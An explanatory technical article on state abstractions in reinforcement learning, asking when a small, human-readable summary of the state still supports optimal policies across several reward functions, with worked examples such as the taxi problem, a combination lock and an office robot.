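# Human-legible state abstractions and whether they suffice for good policies under many objectives

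## States, policies and what a summary must preserve

A state abstraction is a rule that sorts the detailed states of a decision problem into a smaller number of summary states. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns to act from the rewards it receives, have mostly wanted such rules because smaller problems take less time to solve. Abstractions can also help people supervise an agent. A human-legible abstraction summarizes the state in a few named concepts, such as "the passenger is in the taxi", so a person can read what information the agent is acting on and notice when it is wrong.

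An agent that sees only a summary has to act the same way in any two states that share it. Often this does no harm, but for some objectives it rules out the best policy. A summary that is good enough for a taxi driver who earns money by the trip may be inadequate for one whose job is to keep the tyres in good condition.

### A taxi as a Markov decision process

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) uses Thomas Dietterich's taxi problem as its test case. A taxi moves about a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to another. A state consists of four facts: the taxi's column, its row, the passenger's location (one of the marked squares or the taxi) and the passenger's destination. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up or put the passenger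 down. Each action has a reward of −1, except that an illegal attempt to pick up or put down has a reward of −10. A delivery has a reward of 20.

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For example, in Jong and Stone's version of the taxi problem, a move goes sideways with probability 0.2, and when the taxi drives off with its passenger, the destination changes with probability 0.3.

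A policy π assigns an action to every state. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a reward that arrives t steps later counts for γ^t of its face value. Two quantities keep track of this. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Q*(s, a) is the same thing with optimal behaviour afterwards, and it satisfies

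Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and V*(s′) is the largest value of Q*(s′, a′) over all actions a′.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, moves never slip, and the passenger is in the taxi, two squares from a fixed destination. The two moves there each give a reward of −1 and the delivery then gives 20, so Q* for driving on is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 14.3. Q* for putting the passenger down immediately is −10 + 0.9 × 14.3, or about 2.9, because the attempt fails and the taxi still has to make the trip. A policy that takes an action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal. Every finite MDP with γ below 1 has at least one policy that is optimal from every starting state.

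The objective is the reward function R. If a company wants its taxi to save fuel instead of time, it changes R, but the streets stay the same.

### When a person can read the summary

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each detailed state s to a summary state φ(s). In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020), the agent receives φ(s) in place of s at each step.

In the taxi problem, one such function φ leaves out the destination until the passenger is aboard, because until then the taxi should drive to the passenger whatever the destination. It maps the 300 states in which the passenger is waiting somewhere other than the destination to 100 abstract states. After the pick-up, the destination matters nearly everywhere. Jong and Stone found four exceptions near the bottom of the map, where the walls make north a good move for every destination.

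That φ is easy to put into words, but the definition of a state abstraction doesn't require this. A function that sorted the 500 states into 200 groups at random would also qualify. Legibility is an extra condition, and *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) gives it a precise form. The method starts with a bank of K candidate concepts written by people or a language model. Each concept is a yes-or-no question about the state that has a meaning to people, such as whether the paddle's location in a video game is greater than zero. The designer selects k concepts from the bank. The list of k answers is the summary, and the policy maps that list to an action.

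The summary is legible because its concepts have names, there are few of them, and a user can overrule a wrong answer while the agent is running and so change what the agent does next. Raman and colleagues keep k small because a long list is harder to follow, but this limits how many states the summary can distinguish. With k yes-or-no concepts there are at most 2^k summary states, so three concepts give at most eight, and telling all 500 taxi states apart would take at least nine concepts.

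Raman and colleagues treat concepts as a special case of state abstraction, so theorems about all abstractions also apply to legible ones. But classical work on abstraction lets φ be any function, so a theorem that guarantees some small φ is good enough does not guarantee that this φ is legible. It may group states that have nothing in common except a number. For example, it could group all the states from which the best achievable total is 14.3, which is mathematically valid but not much use to someone watching the taxi driver.

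### One summary for many objectives

An abstraction φ is policy-sufficient for a single objective when some policy that depends only on φ(s) is optimal in the detailed MDP. This happens exactly when every group of merged states has an action that is optimal in all of them. Without such an action, any action chosen for the group is suboptimal in at least one of its states.

With many objectives, the order of the quantifiers matters a great deal. Hold S, A, P and γ fixed, and take a set of reward functions. The demanding claim is this:

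> There is one φ such that, for every R in the set, some policy that sees only φ(s) is optimal for R.

The policy may change with the objective, but the summary φ must stay the same. If φ could change too, the requirement would be only that for every R there is some φ and some policy that sees only φ(s) and is optimal. This is always true, because φ can simply report an optimal action. For the taxi, six summary states ("north", "south" and so on) would be enough under any objective. But computing φ would then require solving the problem, and a person who reads "north" could not check it without solving the problem again.

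The demanding claim also has a trivial solution, a φ that merges no states. So the open question is whether a small φ with concepts a person can check suffices for a large set of objectives. There is reason to expect these requirements to conflict. Konidaris (2019) describes a dilemma for any generally intelligent agent, which needs a complex state space to handle a wide range of problems but can feasibly solve many individual tasks only in a formulation made for that task.

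### Five classes of abstraction

When may an agent ignore a detail? By the early 2000s the literature held a good many answers. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted them into five classes, each of which lays down what two states must have in common before φ may merge them. The same three researchers restate the classes, and the theorems about them, as Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From the finest class to the coarsest:

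| Class | What merged states must share | Planning on the summary | Q-learning on the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | For every action, the reward and the probability of reaching each summary state | Gives an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q^π-irrelevance | Q^π for every action, under every policy π | Gives an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
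| Q*-irrelevance | Q* for every action | Gives an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| a*-irrelevance | An optimal action, and its value | Gives an optimal policy | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| Policy-irrelevance | An optimal action | Can give a suboptimal policy | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Model-irrelevance is the strictest condition. In Abel's example, an agent is in a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. Its distance from the left wall affects neither its reward nor its chances of advancing a row, so φ can drop that coordinate and keep only the row. The result is a smaller decision problem that keeps the original's rewards and the probabilities of moving between rows. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) restates the condition as a map that preserves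 the system's dynamics, and notes that this is a strong requirement because often one wants to preserve only the values or only the optimal policies.

Jong and Stone introduced policy-irrelevance, the weakest of these conditions, which is equivalent to policy-sufficiency for one objective. The taxi's φ is an example. It merges states that differ in value, because a passenger going to the far corner of the map needs a longer trip than one going a short way. The merged states share only the best action, which is to go and fetch the passenger.

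Conditions on value lie between these two. The literature defines a*-irrelevance in two slightly different ways. Abel requires merged states to have exactly the same set of optimal actions, while Walsh and colleagues describe preserving the optimal action and its value. These definitions differ only when optimal actions are tied.

#### Why each class implies the next

Li and colleagues proved that every abstraction in one of these classes also belongs to all the coarser ones. Two states merged under model-irrelevance can be compared by the number of steps remaining. With one step left, an action's value is its immediate reward, which is the same in both states. With two steps left, its value is that reward plus the value of the next state, and both states lead to each summary state with the same probability. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps, so Q^π is equal in the two states.

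This argument has a gap because it assumes that the policy π acts the same way in merged states. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample for policies that do not. In it, the same action leads from two merged states to two further merged states, where π chooses different actions. Those actions can earn different rewards, so Q^π can already differ between the first two states. The implication is therefore false if "every policy" includes policies that depend on information φ leaves out, but it holds for policies that depend only on φ(s), which are the only ones that an agent observing only φ(s) can follow.

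The remaining implications still hold under this restriction. Any policy that depends only on φ(s) can be improved by switching, in each state, to the action with the highest Q^π. Merged states have equal Q^π, so they can all switch to the same action, and the improved policy still depends only on φ(s). Repeating this step is called policy iteration, and in a finite MDP it ends at an optimal policy. The Q^π of that policy is Q*, so merged states have equal Q*. The last two implications are immediate. States with the same Q* for every action have the same best actions with the same value, and states that share a best action and its value share a best action.

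None of these implications holds in reverse. Walsh and colleagues separate three of the classes with an example. An agent moves on a small grid with coordinates X and Y, and its state also includes two variables, Color and Counter, each with d possible values. One action advances Counter and always carries a penalty of 1. Another advances Color, with a penalty that increases with Color's current value. Neither action helps the agent reach its goal. Q*-irrelevance must still keep Color, because the value of the action that advances it depends on its current value. a*-irrelevance does not preserve the values of suboptimal actions, so it can drop Color and keep X and Y. Policy-irrelevance keeps only X. With d = 100, each grid position has 10,000 combinations of Color and Counter, which Q*-irrelevance reduces to 100 and a*-irrelevance to one. Planning goes wrong when the state is reduced further,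 to X alone.

#### Planning and learning with a summary

Planning with a summary requires an MDP whose states are the summary states. Abel builds one by giving each summary state a weighted average of the rewards and transition probabilities of the states inside it, with weights that add up to one. The planner then solves this smaller MDP and applies the solution to the original.

This works for Q*-irrelevance because merged states have equal Q*, and hence equal V*, so the equation for Q* depends on the next state only through its summary. Averaging equal values leaves them unchanged, so Q* solves the averaged problem whatever the weights. Under a*-irrelevance, merged states share the same V* and an optimal action, whose average value is exactly V*. An inferior action may have different values in different merged states, so its average depends on the weights. But none of those values exceeds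 V*, so their average doesn't either, and the planner still picks an action that is optimal in the original problem.

Q-learning is a method for agents that do not know P and R. It keeps a table of estimated values, and after each step it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. With a summary in place, the target for the entry Q(φ(s), a) is

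r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′),

with the maximum over actions a′. Here the weights are no longer up to the designer. They are the frequencies with which the agent happens to visit the various members of a group, and these shift as its behaviour shifts. This is why the estimates can fail to settle under a*-irrelevance: the averages for inferior actions depend on the weights. Walsh and colleagues report that they do settle if the agent sticks to a fixed way of exploring, and that the greedy policy, which takes the best-looking action in each summary state, is optimal in either case.

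For policy-irrelevance both guarantees lapse. Merged states may have different V*, and then the average value of a group is simply wrong for some of its members. (All five conditions demand exact equality, which real problems rarely offer; Abel and others have versions that tolerate small differences.)

### An optimal policy that a learner misses

Jong and Stone's example of the failure has only four states apart from the end state. Two variables, X and Y, each take the value 0 or 1. There are two actions, drawn as a solid and a dashed arrow, and the example has no randomness or discounting.

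When X = 1, either action ends the episode. In one of the two states with X = 1, the rich state, both actions give a reward of 3. In the other, the poor state, the solid arrow gives 0 and the dashed arrow gives 1. When X = 0, the solid arrow gives no reward and leads to the rich state, while the dashed arrow gives 1 and leads to the poor state. So at X = 0, solid is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and dashed is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Jong and Stone's estimates from a run of 50 episodes are similar, at 2.81 and 2.93 for solid in the two states with X = 0 and 1.92 and 1.48 for dashed.

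The summary φ(s) = X drops Y. The rule "solid when X = 0, dashed when X = 1" does not use Y and is optimal in all four states, so φ is policy-sufficient by the definition above.

Yet a learner that sees only X picks the wrong action at X = 0 and collects 2 instead of 3. It has one table entry for X = 1 where there should be two. Let w be the share of its visits to X = 1 that land in the rich state. At X = 1, the learner estimates that dashed is worth 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w and that solid is worth 3w, which is never more, so it values the merged state at 1 + 2w. At X = 0, it therefore estimates solid at 0 + (1 + 2w) and dashed at 1 + (1 + 2w). Dashed comes out higher by exactly 1 whatever w is, so the learner takes it.

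More experience will not correct this mistake, because w cancels out of the comparison. The agent also cannot detect the mistake by checking its predictions. Once it has settled on the dashed arrow, it visits only the poor state, so its estimate for X = 1 falls towards 1 and it correctly predicts a total of 2.

The taxi's φ also merges states of unequal value, but this doesn't harm planning because the taxi cannot choose where its passenger wants to go. In the four-state example, the agent's action determines whether it ends up in the rich state or the poor one, and the summary leaves out the consequences of that choice.

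Jong and Stone credit the general observation to Andrew McCallum, who noted in 1995 that the distinctions an agent needs to represent an optimal policy may not be enough for it to learn that policy. Abel likewise writes that the existence of a good policy on the summary is necessary but not sufficient for learning one. This distinction also explains how he can list a value loss of zero for policy-irrelevance in one table of his survey, yet state in the planning theorem that policy-irrelevance does not always preserve the optimal policy. The table covers the best policy that exists on the summary, while the theorem covers the policy that a planner finds by solving the averaged problem. In the four-state example, the best policy earns 3 and the planner's policy earns 2.

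How much this matters depends on the search method. Only four deterministic policies depend on X alone. Starting from X = 0, the two that begin with solid get a total reward of 3, and the two that begin with dashed get 2 and 1. An agent that tried each policy for a whole episode and compared the totals would find an optimal one. It would never have to estimate the value of the merged state, the step that misleads Q-learning. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies may still work under policy-irrelevance. Trying every policy is easy when there are four, but with k yes-or-no concepts and six actions there are up to 6 to the power 2^k deterministic policies. For k = 3 that is already about 1.7 million, so the agent would need a more efficient way to search than trying them all.

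Jong and Stone's remedy keeps the full state available and turns each abstraction into an extra action of the form "behave for a while as though Y did not exist". The agent learns when to use such an action just as it learns when to use any other, and can discard it where it performs badly.

Jong and Stone also had to find out which variables were irrelevant. In the rich state both arrows are worth 3, but the run of 50 episodes gave estimates of 3.00 and 2.60. Anyone who trusted those estimates would wrongly conclude that the agent needs Y. Jong and Stone therefore repeated the learning 25 times and applied a statistical test, which correctly accepted the hypothesis that Y is irrelevant and rejected the same hypothesis for X. The results on the taxi problem were mixed. In their talk slides, they show four rules that the procedure discovered and mark the one about the passenger's destination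 as good, two as errors of testing or classification, and one as specific to the task.

Pruning a list of concepts by considering them one at a time can also discard relevant information. If the list contains the same relevant variable twice, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but removing both loses the variable.

### The reward function in every definition

Each of the five classes depends on one particular R. Model-irrelevance uses R directly, since it requires merged states to have equal rewards. The other four use it indirectly, through Q^π, Q* or the optimal actions, which are all computed from R. The theorems therefore guarantee an optimal policy only for the objective used in the definition.

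In model-irrelevance, the condition on transition probabilities does not depend on R. Zhang and colleagues write it as a separate equation, and the reward enters through a second equation, which covers what the environment shows the agent. The value-based classes cannot be separated this way, because Q* combines the rewards of all future steps with the probabilities of reaching them. This dependence on reward can make a summary useless for a new objective. In Walsh and colleagues' grid, all three of the summaries they compute correctly leave out the counter, since no reward depends on its position. None of them would help an agent whose new objective is to stop the counter at seven.

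## A combination lock whose winning code changes

The same failure can occur in a very small world. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) describes a three-by-three grid in which an agent can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the rightmost column gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving right is best everywhere, so φ can merge the whole grid into a single summary state. If the goal moves to the middle column, an agent on the left should still go right, but an agent on the right should go left, and both see the same summary. If the agent is equally likely to start on either side, the best it can do is choose left or right with equal probability at every step, which takes two moves on average instead of one.

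Testing the one-state summary on its original objective would not reveal this weakness. The summary is only policy-irrelevant, but planning with it still works here. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, average the nine cells of a similar grid into one state. Moving right then has a reward of 1/3 and the other moves have none, so a planner still chooses to move right.

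A φ that keeps the column and drops the row has three summary states and suffices for both goals, but it fails if the goal becomes the middle row.

### Three dials and two summaries

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a transfer experiment on a combination lock. The lock has three dials, each with the digits 0 to 4, so it has 125 states. Each of the three actions turns one dial forward by one digit, wrapping from 4 to 0. In the Training Lock, the right dial is broken and spins at random after every step. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the left and middle dials both show 4. Since the right dial affects neither the reward nor the other dials, a summary that ignores it has only 25 states and loses nothing relevant to the reward.

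Lehnert and Littman computed two summaries from the Training Lock. One is the coarsest Q\*-irrelevant summary. The other is reward-predictive, which means that merged states must lead to the same expected rewards under any sequence of actions. Formally, there must be functions g₁, g₂, … such that, for every state s and every sequence a₁, …, a_t,

E[r_t | s, a₁, …, a_t] = g_t(φ(s), a₁, …, a_t).

In position (3, 1), the left dial is at 3 and the middle dial is at 1. The lock is then four turns from opening, one on the left and three in the middle. Positions (2, 2) and (1, 3) are also four turns away. In all three, turning either working dial leaves three turns to go, and turning the broken one leaves four. Each action therefore has the same Q\* value in all three positions, so the Q\*-irrelevant summary merges them. That summary has 16 states, most of which amount to a count of the turns remaining.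 The reward-predictive summary keeps the positions apart, because one left turn followed by three middle turns opens the lock only from (3, 1). It needs a separate state for each of the 25 combinations of left and middle digits.

Both test locks reverse the direction of the left dial. Test Lock 1 opens with the left dial at 2 and the middle dial at 3, and its right dial still spins. Test Lock 2 opens with the left dial at 2 and the right dial at 3, and its middle dial spins instead. Lehnert and Littman ran Q-learning on both locks with each summary held fixed, and averaged the results over 20 runs. For comparison, they also ran it with no summary and with a handwritten one that ignores whichever dial is spinning.

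| Summary | Test Lock 1 | Test Lock 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten for each lock | Much faster than no summary | Much faster than no summary |
| Q\*-irrelevant on the Training Lock | Slower than no summary | Slower than no summary |
| Reward-predictive on the Training Lock | Almost as fast as the handwritten one | Slower than no summary |

The Q\*-irrelevant summary fails because the count of turns remaining refers to the old code. On Test Lock 1, an agent at (2, 2) should turn only the middle dial and an agent at (1, 3) should turn only the left one. The summary merges these states, so no policy based on it is optimal. The two states would still need different actions if the Training Lock kept its mechanism and only its code changed to (2, 3), so the reversed dial doesn't cause the failure. Test Lock 2 has a similar conflict, since the group includes states where only the right dial needs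 turning and others where only the left dial does.

By contrast, the 25-state summary is policy-sufficient for each of the 25 codes that someone could set on the left and middle dials. Covering all the codes instead of one takes nine more summary states, 25 rather than 16.

### A dial the agent does not need to see

Lehnert and Littman explain the poor result on Test Lock 2 by correctly pointing out that the summary leaves out the right dial, which now matters for predicting rewards. But that summary, "ignore the right dial", is still policy-sufficient for Test Lock 2 if the episode ends when the lock opens. One optimal policy is to turn the left dial until it shows 2, then turn the right dial until the lock opens. This policy doesn't depend on what the right dial shows, and it uses the fewest possible turns from every state because the order of the turns makes no difference.

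The learning fails, as it does in Jong and Stone's four-state example. When the left dial is at 2, turning the right dial sometimes opens the lock and sometimes doesn't, but the agent's summary is the same in both cases, so its estimate for that action keeps jumping. The learning rate in the experiment was 0.9, so each new observation replaced nine-tenths of the old estimate, which probably made the jumps worse.

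A later experiment supports this reading. In *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022) built a lock whose state is a picture of three handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to summarise the pictures on a lock with a spinning right dial, and it produced 100 summary states, one for each pair of left and middle digits, which left out the right dial. They then froze the summary and had agents learn three new locks. On one of these, the left dial spun and the code was 9 in the middle and 9 on the right, so the code depended on the dial that the summary left out. The frozen summary still made learning faster than starting from random weights. The gain was larger than on the two locks where the right dial stayed irrelevant, which Lehnert and colleagues had not expected. They attribute this to the agent learning to turn the middle dial to 9 and then keep turning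 the right dial until the reward came.

This trick depends on the objective. Suppose Test Lock 2 instead gave its reward at every step the dials stayed at the code, without ending the episode. The best policy would turn the right dial to 3 and leave it there. An agent that cannot see the right dial cannot detect when to stop. If it keeps turning, it collects the reward on one step in five, whereas an agent that sees the dial collects it on every step. With the same mechanism, the summary therefore suffices for opening the lock but not for keeping it open.

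### Larger tests of reuse

Besides the lock, which is small enough to analyse by hand, Lehnert and Littman compared the two kinds of summary on two 100-cell grid worlds, Task A and Task B, with different barrier and goal positions. Any move fails with probability 0.05. They first used simple rules to make two summaries of Task A, each with 50 summary states. One rule grouped neighbouring cells, which roughly preserves the agent's location. The other grouped cells with similar Q\*, which put two opposite corners together because they were equally far from a goal. Both summaries were good enough for Task A. In Task B the two corners needed different actions, and the agent using the Q\*-based summary had not reached the goal when the run timed out after 5,000 steps.

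They then repeated the comparison with learned summaries. An agent received a fixed batch of experience from Task B and had to use it to compute a policy without changing the summary learned on Task A. A batch counted as a success if the resulting policy reached the goal within 22 steps, which is close to optimal, in all 20 test runs. With the reward-predictive summary, agents often succeeded with smaller batches than an agent that used no summary, but with the value-based summary they almost never did. Every run either finished within 22 steps or hit the 5,000-step limit.

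The difference could still have come from these particular learning methods rather than the criteria behind them. In their 2020 paper, Lehnert and colleagues ruled this out for tasks with nine states by trying every possible summary, which meant all 21,147 ways to partition the states. They scored each partition on one task, both by the total reward its policy earned and by its error in predicting rewards. They then tested the best 5% by each score on the other tasks. In all three families of tasks, the partitions chosen for prediction earned more on average than those chosen for reward. In the third family, which consisted of grids that cannot be compressed without loss, this advantage shrank when only three summary states were allowed.

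Their main result concerns an agent that meets 20 tasks in a row and keeps a library of summaries. Each task has nine states built on one of two hidden three-state structures, one of which underlies 75% of the tasks. The effects of the actions and the rewarded transition change from task to task. On average over 100 sequences, an agent that chose summaries by how well they predicted rewards needed only two, and it used them in the right proportions. An agent that chose them by how much reward they allowed needed at least four or five to do equally well. The agents scored summaries using complete tables of transitions and rewards, and the experimenters had built an exact three-state summary into every task. So the result shows that a predictive summary is easier to reuse when tasks share a structure, but not how often real tasks share one.

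In a further experiment, agents learned five mazes by trial and error, without the complete tables. Each maze had 100 cells and an irrelevant variable, such as whether the light was on, which doubled the number of states to 200. The predictive agent learned to disregard the light in one maze and reused that summary in that maze's mirror image, where every correct move was different. The reward-based agent reused a summary only once, in a task identical to one it had already solved.

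### Rewards that respect the partition

Lehnert and Littman end with a table that lists bisimulation, another name for model-irrelevance, as generalising to variations in rewards. In its plain form, this claim is false. The column summary of the three-by-three grid is a bisimulation when the goal is a column, but it is useless when the goal is the middle row.

Suppose φ is model-irrelevant for R, and R is replaced with R′ while the transition probabilities stay the same. The condition on transitions still holds, so φ is also model-irrelevant for R′ if R′ respects the partition, meaning that for each action a, R′(s, a) is equal for all states s in a merged group. If R′ takes different values within a group, the guarantee no longer holds, although φ may still happen to support an optimal policy, as it does on Test Lock 2. Lehnert and Littman say in their text that representations generalise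 only to changes that approximately preserve the structure of the summary, so the table should be read with that limit in mind.

The condition is demanding. A reward function for the Training Lock has 375 free values, one for each pairing of 125 states with three actions, but only 75 if it respects the 25-state partition. A random reward function would almost certainly violate the condition, but people don't choose their objectives at random, and many natural families of objectives satisfy it. In another of the 2020 experiments, an agent learned to play a scale on a guitar, where several finger positions produce the same note. Its summary merged those positions, and it could play a second scale correctly after ten episodes of practice. Any objective that depends only on which notes sound respects that partition, but an objective of moving the hand as little as possible doesn't.

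The table's claim that reward-predictive summaries generalise across all policies that depend on the summary needs a further qualification. The definition covers only action sequences fixed in advance, whereas a policy can react to what happens. Suppose that in states A and B an agent can either stop with a reward of 0.75 or continue. Continuing from A leads to a state where each of two buttons gives a reward of 0.5. Continuing from B leads, with equal probability, to a state where only the left button gives a reward or to one where only the right button does. That reward is 1, and the agent can see which button gives it. A fixed action sequence has the same expected rewards from A as from B, so a reward-predictive summary may merge them. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should stop at A, where continuing is worth 0.45, and continue at B, where it is worth 0.9. The merged summary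 therefore isn't policy-sufficient even for its own objective. Model-irrelevance would keep A and B separate. The two conditions produce the same partition on the lock, so this doesn't affect the experiment.

Recent methods train neural networks to satisfy such conditions approximately, and they depend on the reward in the same way. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports that a bisimulation-based representation became much less sensitive to a position's y coordinate when the reward changed from depending on both x and y to depending only on x. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) presents a method that discards whatever doesn't influence the reward, such as distracting backgrounds, and lists among its limitations that a new reward requires a new representation. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement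 Learning* (2026) proves a result about sharing summaries between tasks with different states and transitions, but the proof requires the reward to be a weighted sum of outcomes with the same weights in both tasks. The result therefore doesn't cover a change of objective.

Anyone who reads the summary "ignore the right dial" can easily understand exactly what the agent ignores, but they also need to know the objective to see whether it matters. Suppose the Training Lock keeps its mechanism and its owner adopts a new objective, under which the agent gains a point for turning the left dial while the right dial shows 0 and loses a point for turning the left dial at any other time. An agent that sees the right dial turns the left one on a fifth of the steps and earns 0.2 points per step. For an agent that ignores the right dial, each turn of the left one has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 =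 −0.6, so its best policy is never to turn it, which earns nothing.

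## A robot with two objectives and the trade-off between them

A robot in an office building delivers parcels on some days and cleans on others. To deliver well it has to know whether it is carrying a parcel, and to clean well it has to know whether the floor in front of it is dirty. A designer who knows about both jobs in advance can keep every distinction that matters for either one. This prepares the robot for each job on its own, but not always for a day when it has to trade one off against the other.

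### Keeping every distinction that some objective needs

Suppose the designer has a partition of the states for each listed objective. The common refinement of these partitions merges two states only if every partition merges them. For two partitions, *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) defines the common refinement as the set of non-empty overlaps between a block of one and a block of the other.

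If each partition is policy-sufficient for its own objective, the common refinement is policy-sufficient for all the objectives. Splitting a group of merged states keeps every existing policy available, because the agent can choose the same action in both halves. If the states in the group had equal Q\* values, the states within each half still do. So if every partition is Q\*-irrelevant for its own objective, planning and Q-learning on the common refinement still find an optimal policy for each objective.

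Supporting more objectives can require many more summary states. Suppose there are k lamps, each on or off, and k objectives, where objective i rewards pressing a green button when lamp i is on and a red button when it is off. Any one of these objectives needs only two summary states. But two states that differ in lamp i call for different actions under objective i, so a summary that works for all k objectives must distinguish all 2^k combinations. Ten objectives need 1,024 summary states, and twenty need more than a million. This growth is harder on a learner than on a human reader, because the reader's list of named facts grows by one entry per objective, while a table of Q-values needs a row for every combination.

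The growth is much slower when the objectives depend on the same facts. On Lehnert and Littman's combination lock, the coarsest Q\*-irrelevant summary for the code (4, 4) has 16 states, and so does the one for the code (2, 3) on the same mechanism. Their common refinement has 23 states, far fewer than 16 × 16 = 256. It distinguishes all 25 combinations of the left and middle digits, except that it merges (1, 1) with (0, 2) and (1, 0) with (0, 1). Adding any code with the left dial at 1 separates these pairs too, and further codes on the same two dials then add no more states. The designer still needs to limit the list of objectives, because an agent that must be ready for any reward function can merge almost nothing.

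### Learning what matters from sample tasks

Often the designer has no list of objectives, only some past tasks. Walsh and colleagues propose the General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm (GATA) for this situation. It applies to worlds whose states consist of named variables, and it has five steps:

1. Draw m source tasks from a distribution and solve each one.
2. Compute an abstraction of some chosen class, such as Q\*-irrelevance, for each solved task.
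3. Find the variables that each abstraction depends on.
4. Keep a variable if it matters in any of the source tasks.
5. Apply the resulting list of variables to new tasks.

(The paper's definition of a relevant variable has its condition the wrong way round, and describes a variable that the agent can ignore.)

GATA often keeps more than the common refinement does, because it has to either keep a variable in every state or drop it in every state. In the taxi problem, it would keep the passenger's destination even before the pick-up, when the destination doesn't matter. But a list of variables is easy to read and carries over to tasks of a different size.

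In Walsh and colleagues' grid world, the number d of values that Color and Counter can take differs from task to task. GATA's summary grows in proportion to d under Q\*-irrelevance, which has to keep Color, but stays the same size under a\*-irrelevance. Walsh and colleagues measure the benefit of transfer by dividing the expected time to solve a new task without transfer by the expected time with it. This ratio is at least 1 for Q\*-irrelevance and a\*-irrelevance, although it leaves out the time spent solving the source tasks. It is 0 for policy-irrelevance, because the planner never finds an optimal policy.

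Their theorem extends the single-task planning guarantees to the new task as long as m is large. They don't say how large, and they acknowledge that the selected variables may be insufficient if m is small or the new task is rare.

In *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) do give a sufficient number of tasks, but for a weaker requirement. The states and actions stay fixed, while rewards and transitions vary with the task, which is drawn from an unknown distribution. They merge two states if some condition, such as equal Q\*, holds in at least about 1 − δ of the tasks, rather than in every task. They call the result a PAC abstraction, after "probably approximately correct" learning. For any given pair of states, ln(2/δ)/ε² solved tasks are enough to estimate the share of tasks where the condition holds to within ε, with probability at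 least 1 − δ. The experiments set both δ and ε to 0.1, which gives 300 tasks.

Merging states under this condition can lose value. If a merge that satisfies the condition loses at most τ in a single task, and V_max is the largest possible value, then Abel argues that the expected loss is at most (1 − 3δ)τ + 3δV_max. With δ = 0.1, the second term alone is 30% of V_max, though he expects real losses to be lower. The loss is also an average over tasks, which is a concern for objectives that are rare but important. If one task in fifty is a fire drill, a summary with δ = 0.1 may omit the location of the fire exit.

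Merging states pair by pair can also group states that don't meet the threshold for merging. Suppose state A is interchangeable with B in 90% of tasks, and B with C in 90%. A and C may then be interchangeable in only 80%, but a rule that merges every pair at or above 90% would still put all three together.

Abel tested such summaries on an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, with a goal in one of three corners. Each cell also had a colour, which the agent could change but which affected nothing else. Averaged over 100 tasks, Q-learning earned more reward with the learned abstractions than without them. In a 15-by-15 version without colours, the abstractions reduced about 200 states to about 150 and barely changed learning. Abel also tried a handwritten summary that recorded only which room the agent was in. It was by far the easiest to read, but it ruined learning. *Towards Continual Reinforcement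 Learning* (2020), a review of the field, adds that the guarantee for PAC abstractions holds only in tabular settings, where the agent stores a separate entry for each state.

Abel also proves that a summary whose loss is guaranteed to be small can make R-Max fail. R-Max is a learning algorithm that tries each action a fixed number of times before using its estimate of what that action does. His example is a row of three positions with the actions left, right and loop. Looping earns 0.001 in the first two positions and 1 in the third. The summary merges the first two, which is harmless on its own because moving right is best in both. But R-Max rotates through left, right and loop, so it moves back and forth between the first two positions and never reaches the third. Its learned model therefore includes no way to reach the third position, and it ends up earning 0.001 per step.

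### When one trip can do both jobs

A summary that works for every objective on a list may still fail for a mixture of them. Suppose the office robot can start in either of two places, s₁ and s₂. In both, it can stay and earn 0.75 each for delivery and cleaning, or enter a nearby room, which earns nothing in itself. In the room after s₁, the robot has only one action, such as carrying a sack of rubbish to the depot, and it earns 1 on both objectives. The room after s₂ has a parcel and a dirty floor, but the robot has time for only one of them, so it can earn either 1 for delivery or 1 for cleaning. Rewards are not discounted.

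Delivery has a weight of w and cleaning has a weight of 1 − w. The table shows the value of each choice if the robot acts optimally afterwards.

| Choice | Delivery alone | Cleaning alone | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, at s₁ or s₂ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Enter from s₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enter from s₂ | 1 | 1 | max(w, 1 − w) |

For each objective alone, Q\* is the same at s₁ as at s₂. The coarsest Q\*-irrelevant summaries for delivery and for cleaning therefore both merge the two states, and so does their common refinement. Merging does no harm on a delivery day or a cleaning day, because the robot should enter from both places. But when w lies between 0.25 and 0.75, max(w, 1 − w) is below 0.75, so the robot should enter from s₁ and stay at s₂. No policy based on the merged summary can do this. With equal weights and an equal chance of starting in either place, every such policy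 averages 0.75, even if it randomises, while a robot that can tell the places apart averages 0.875.
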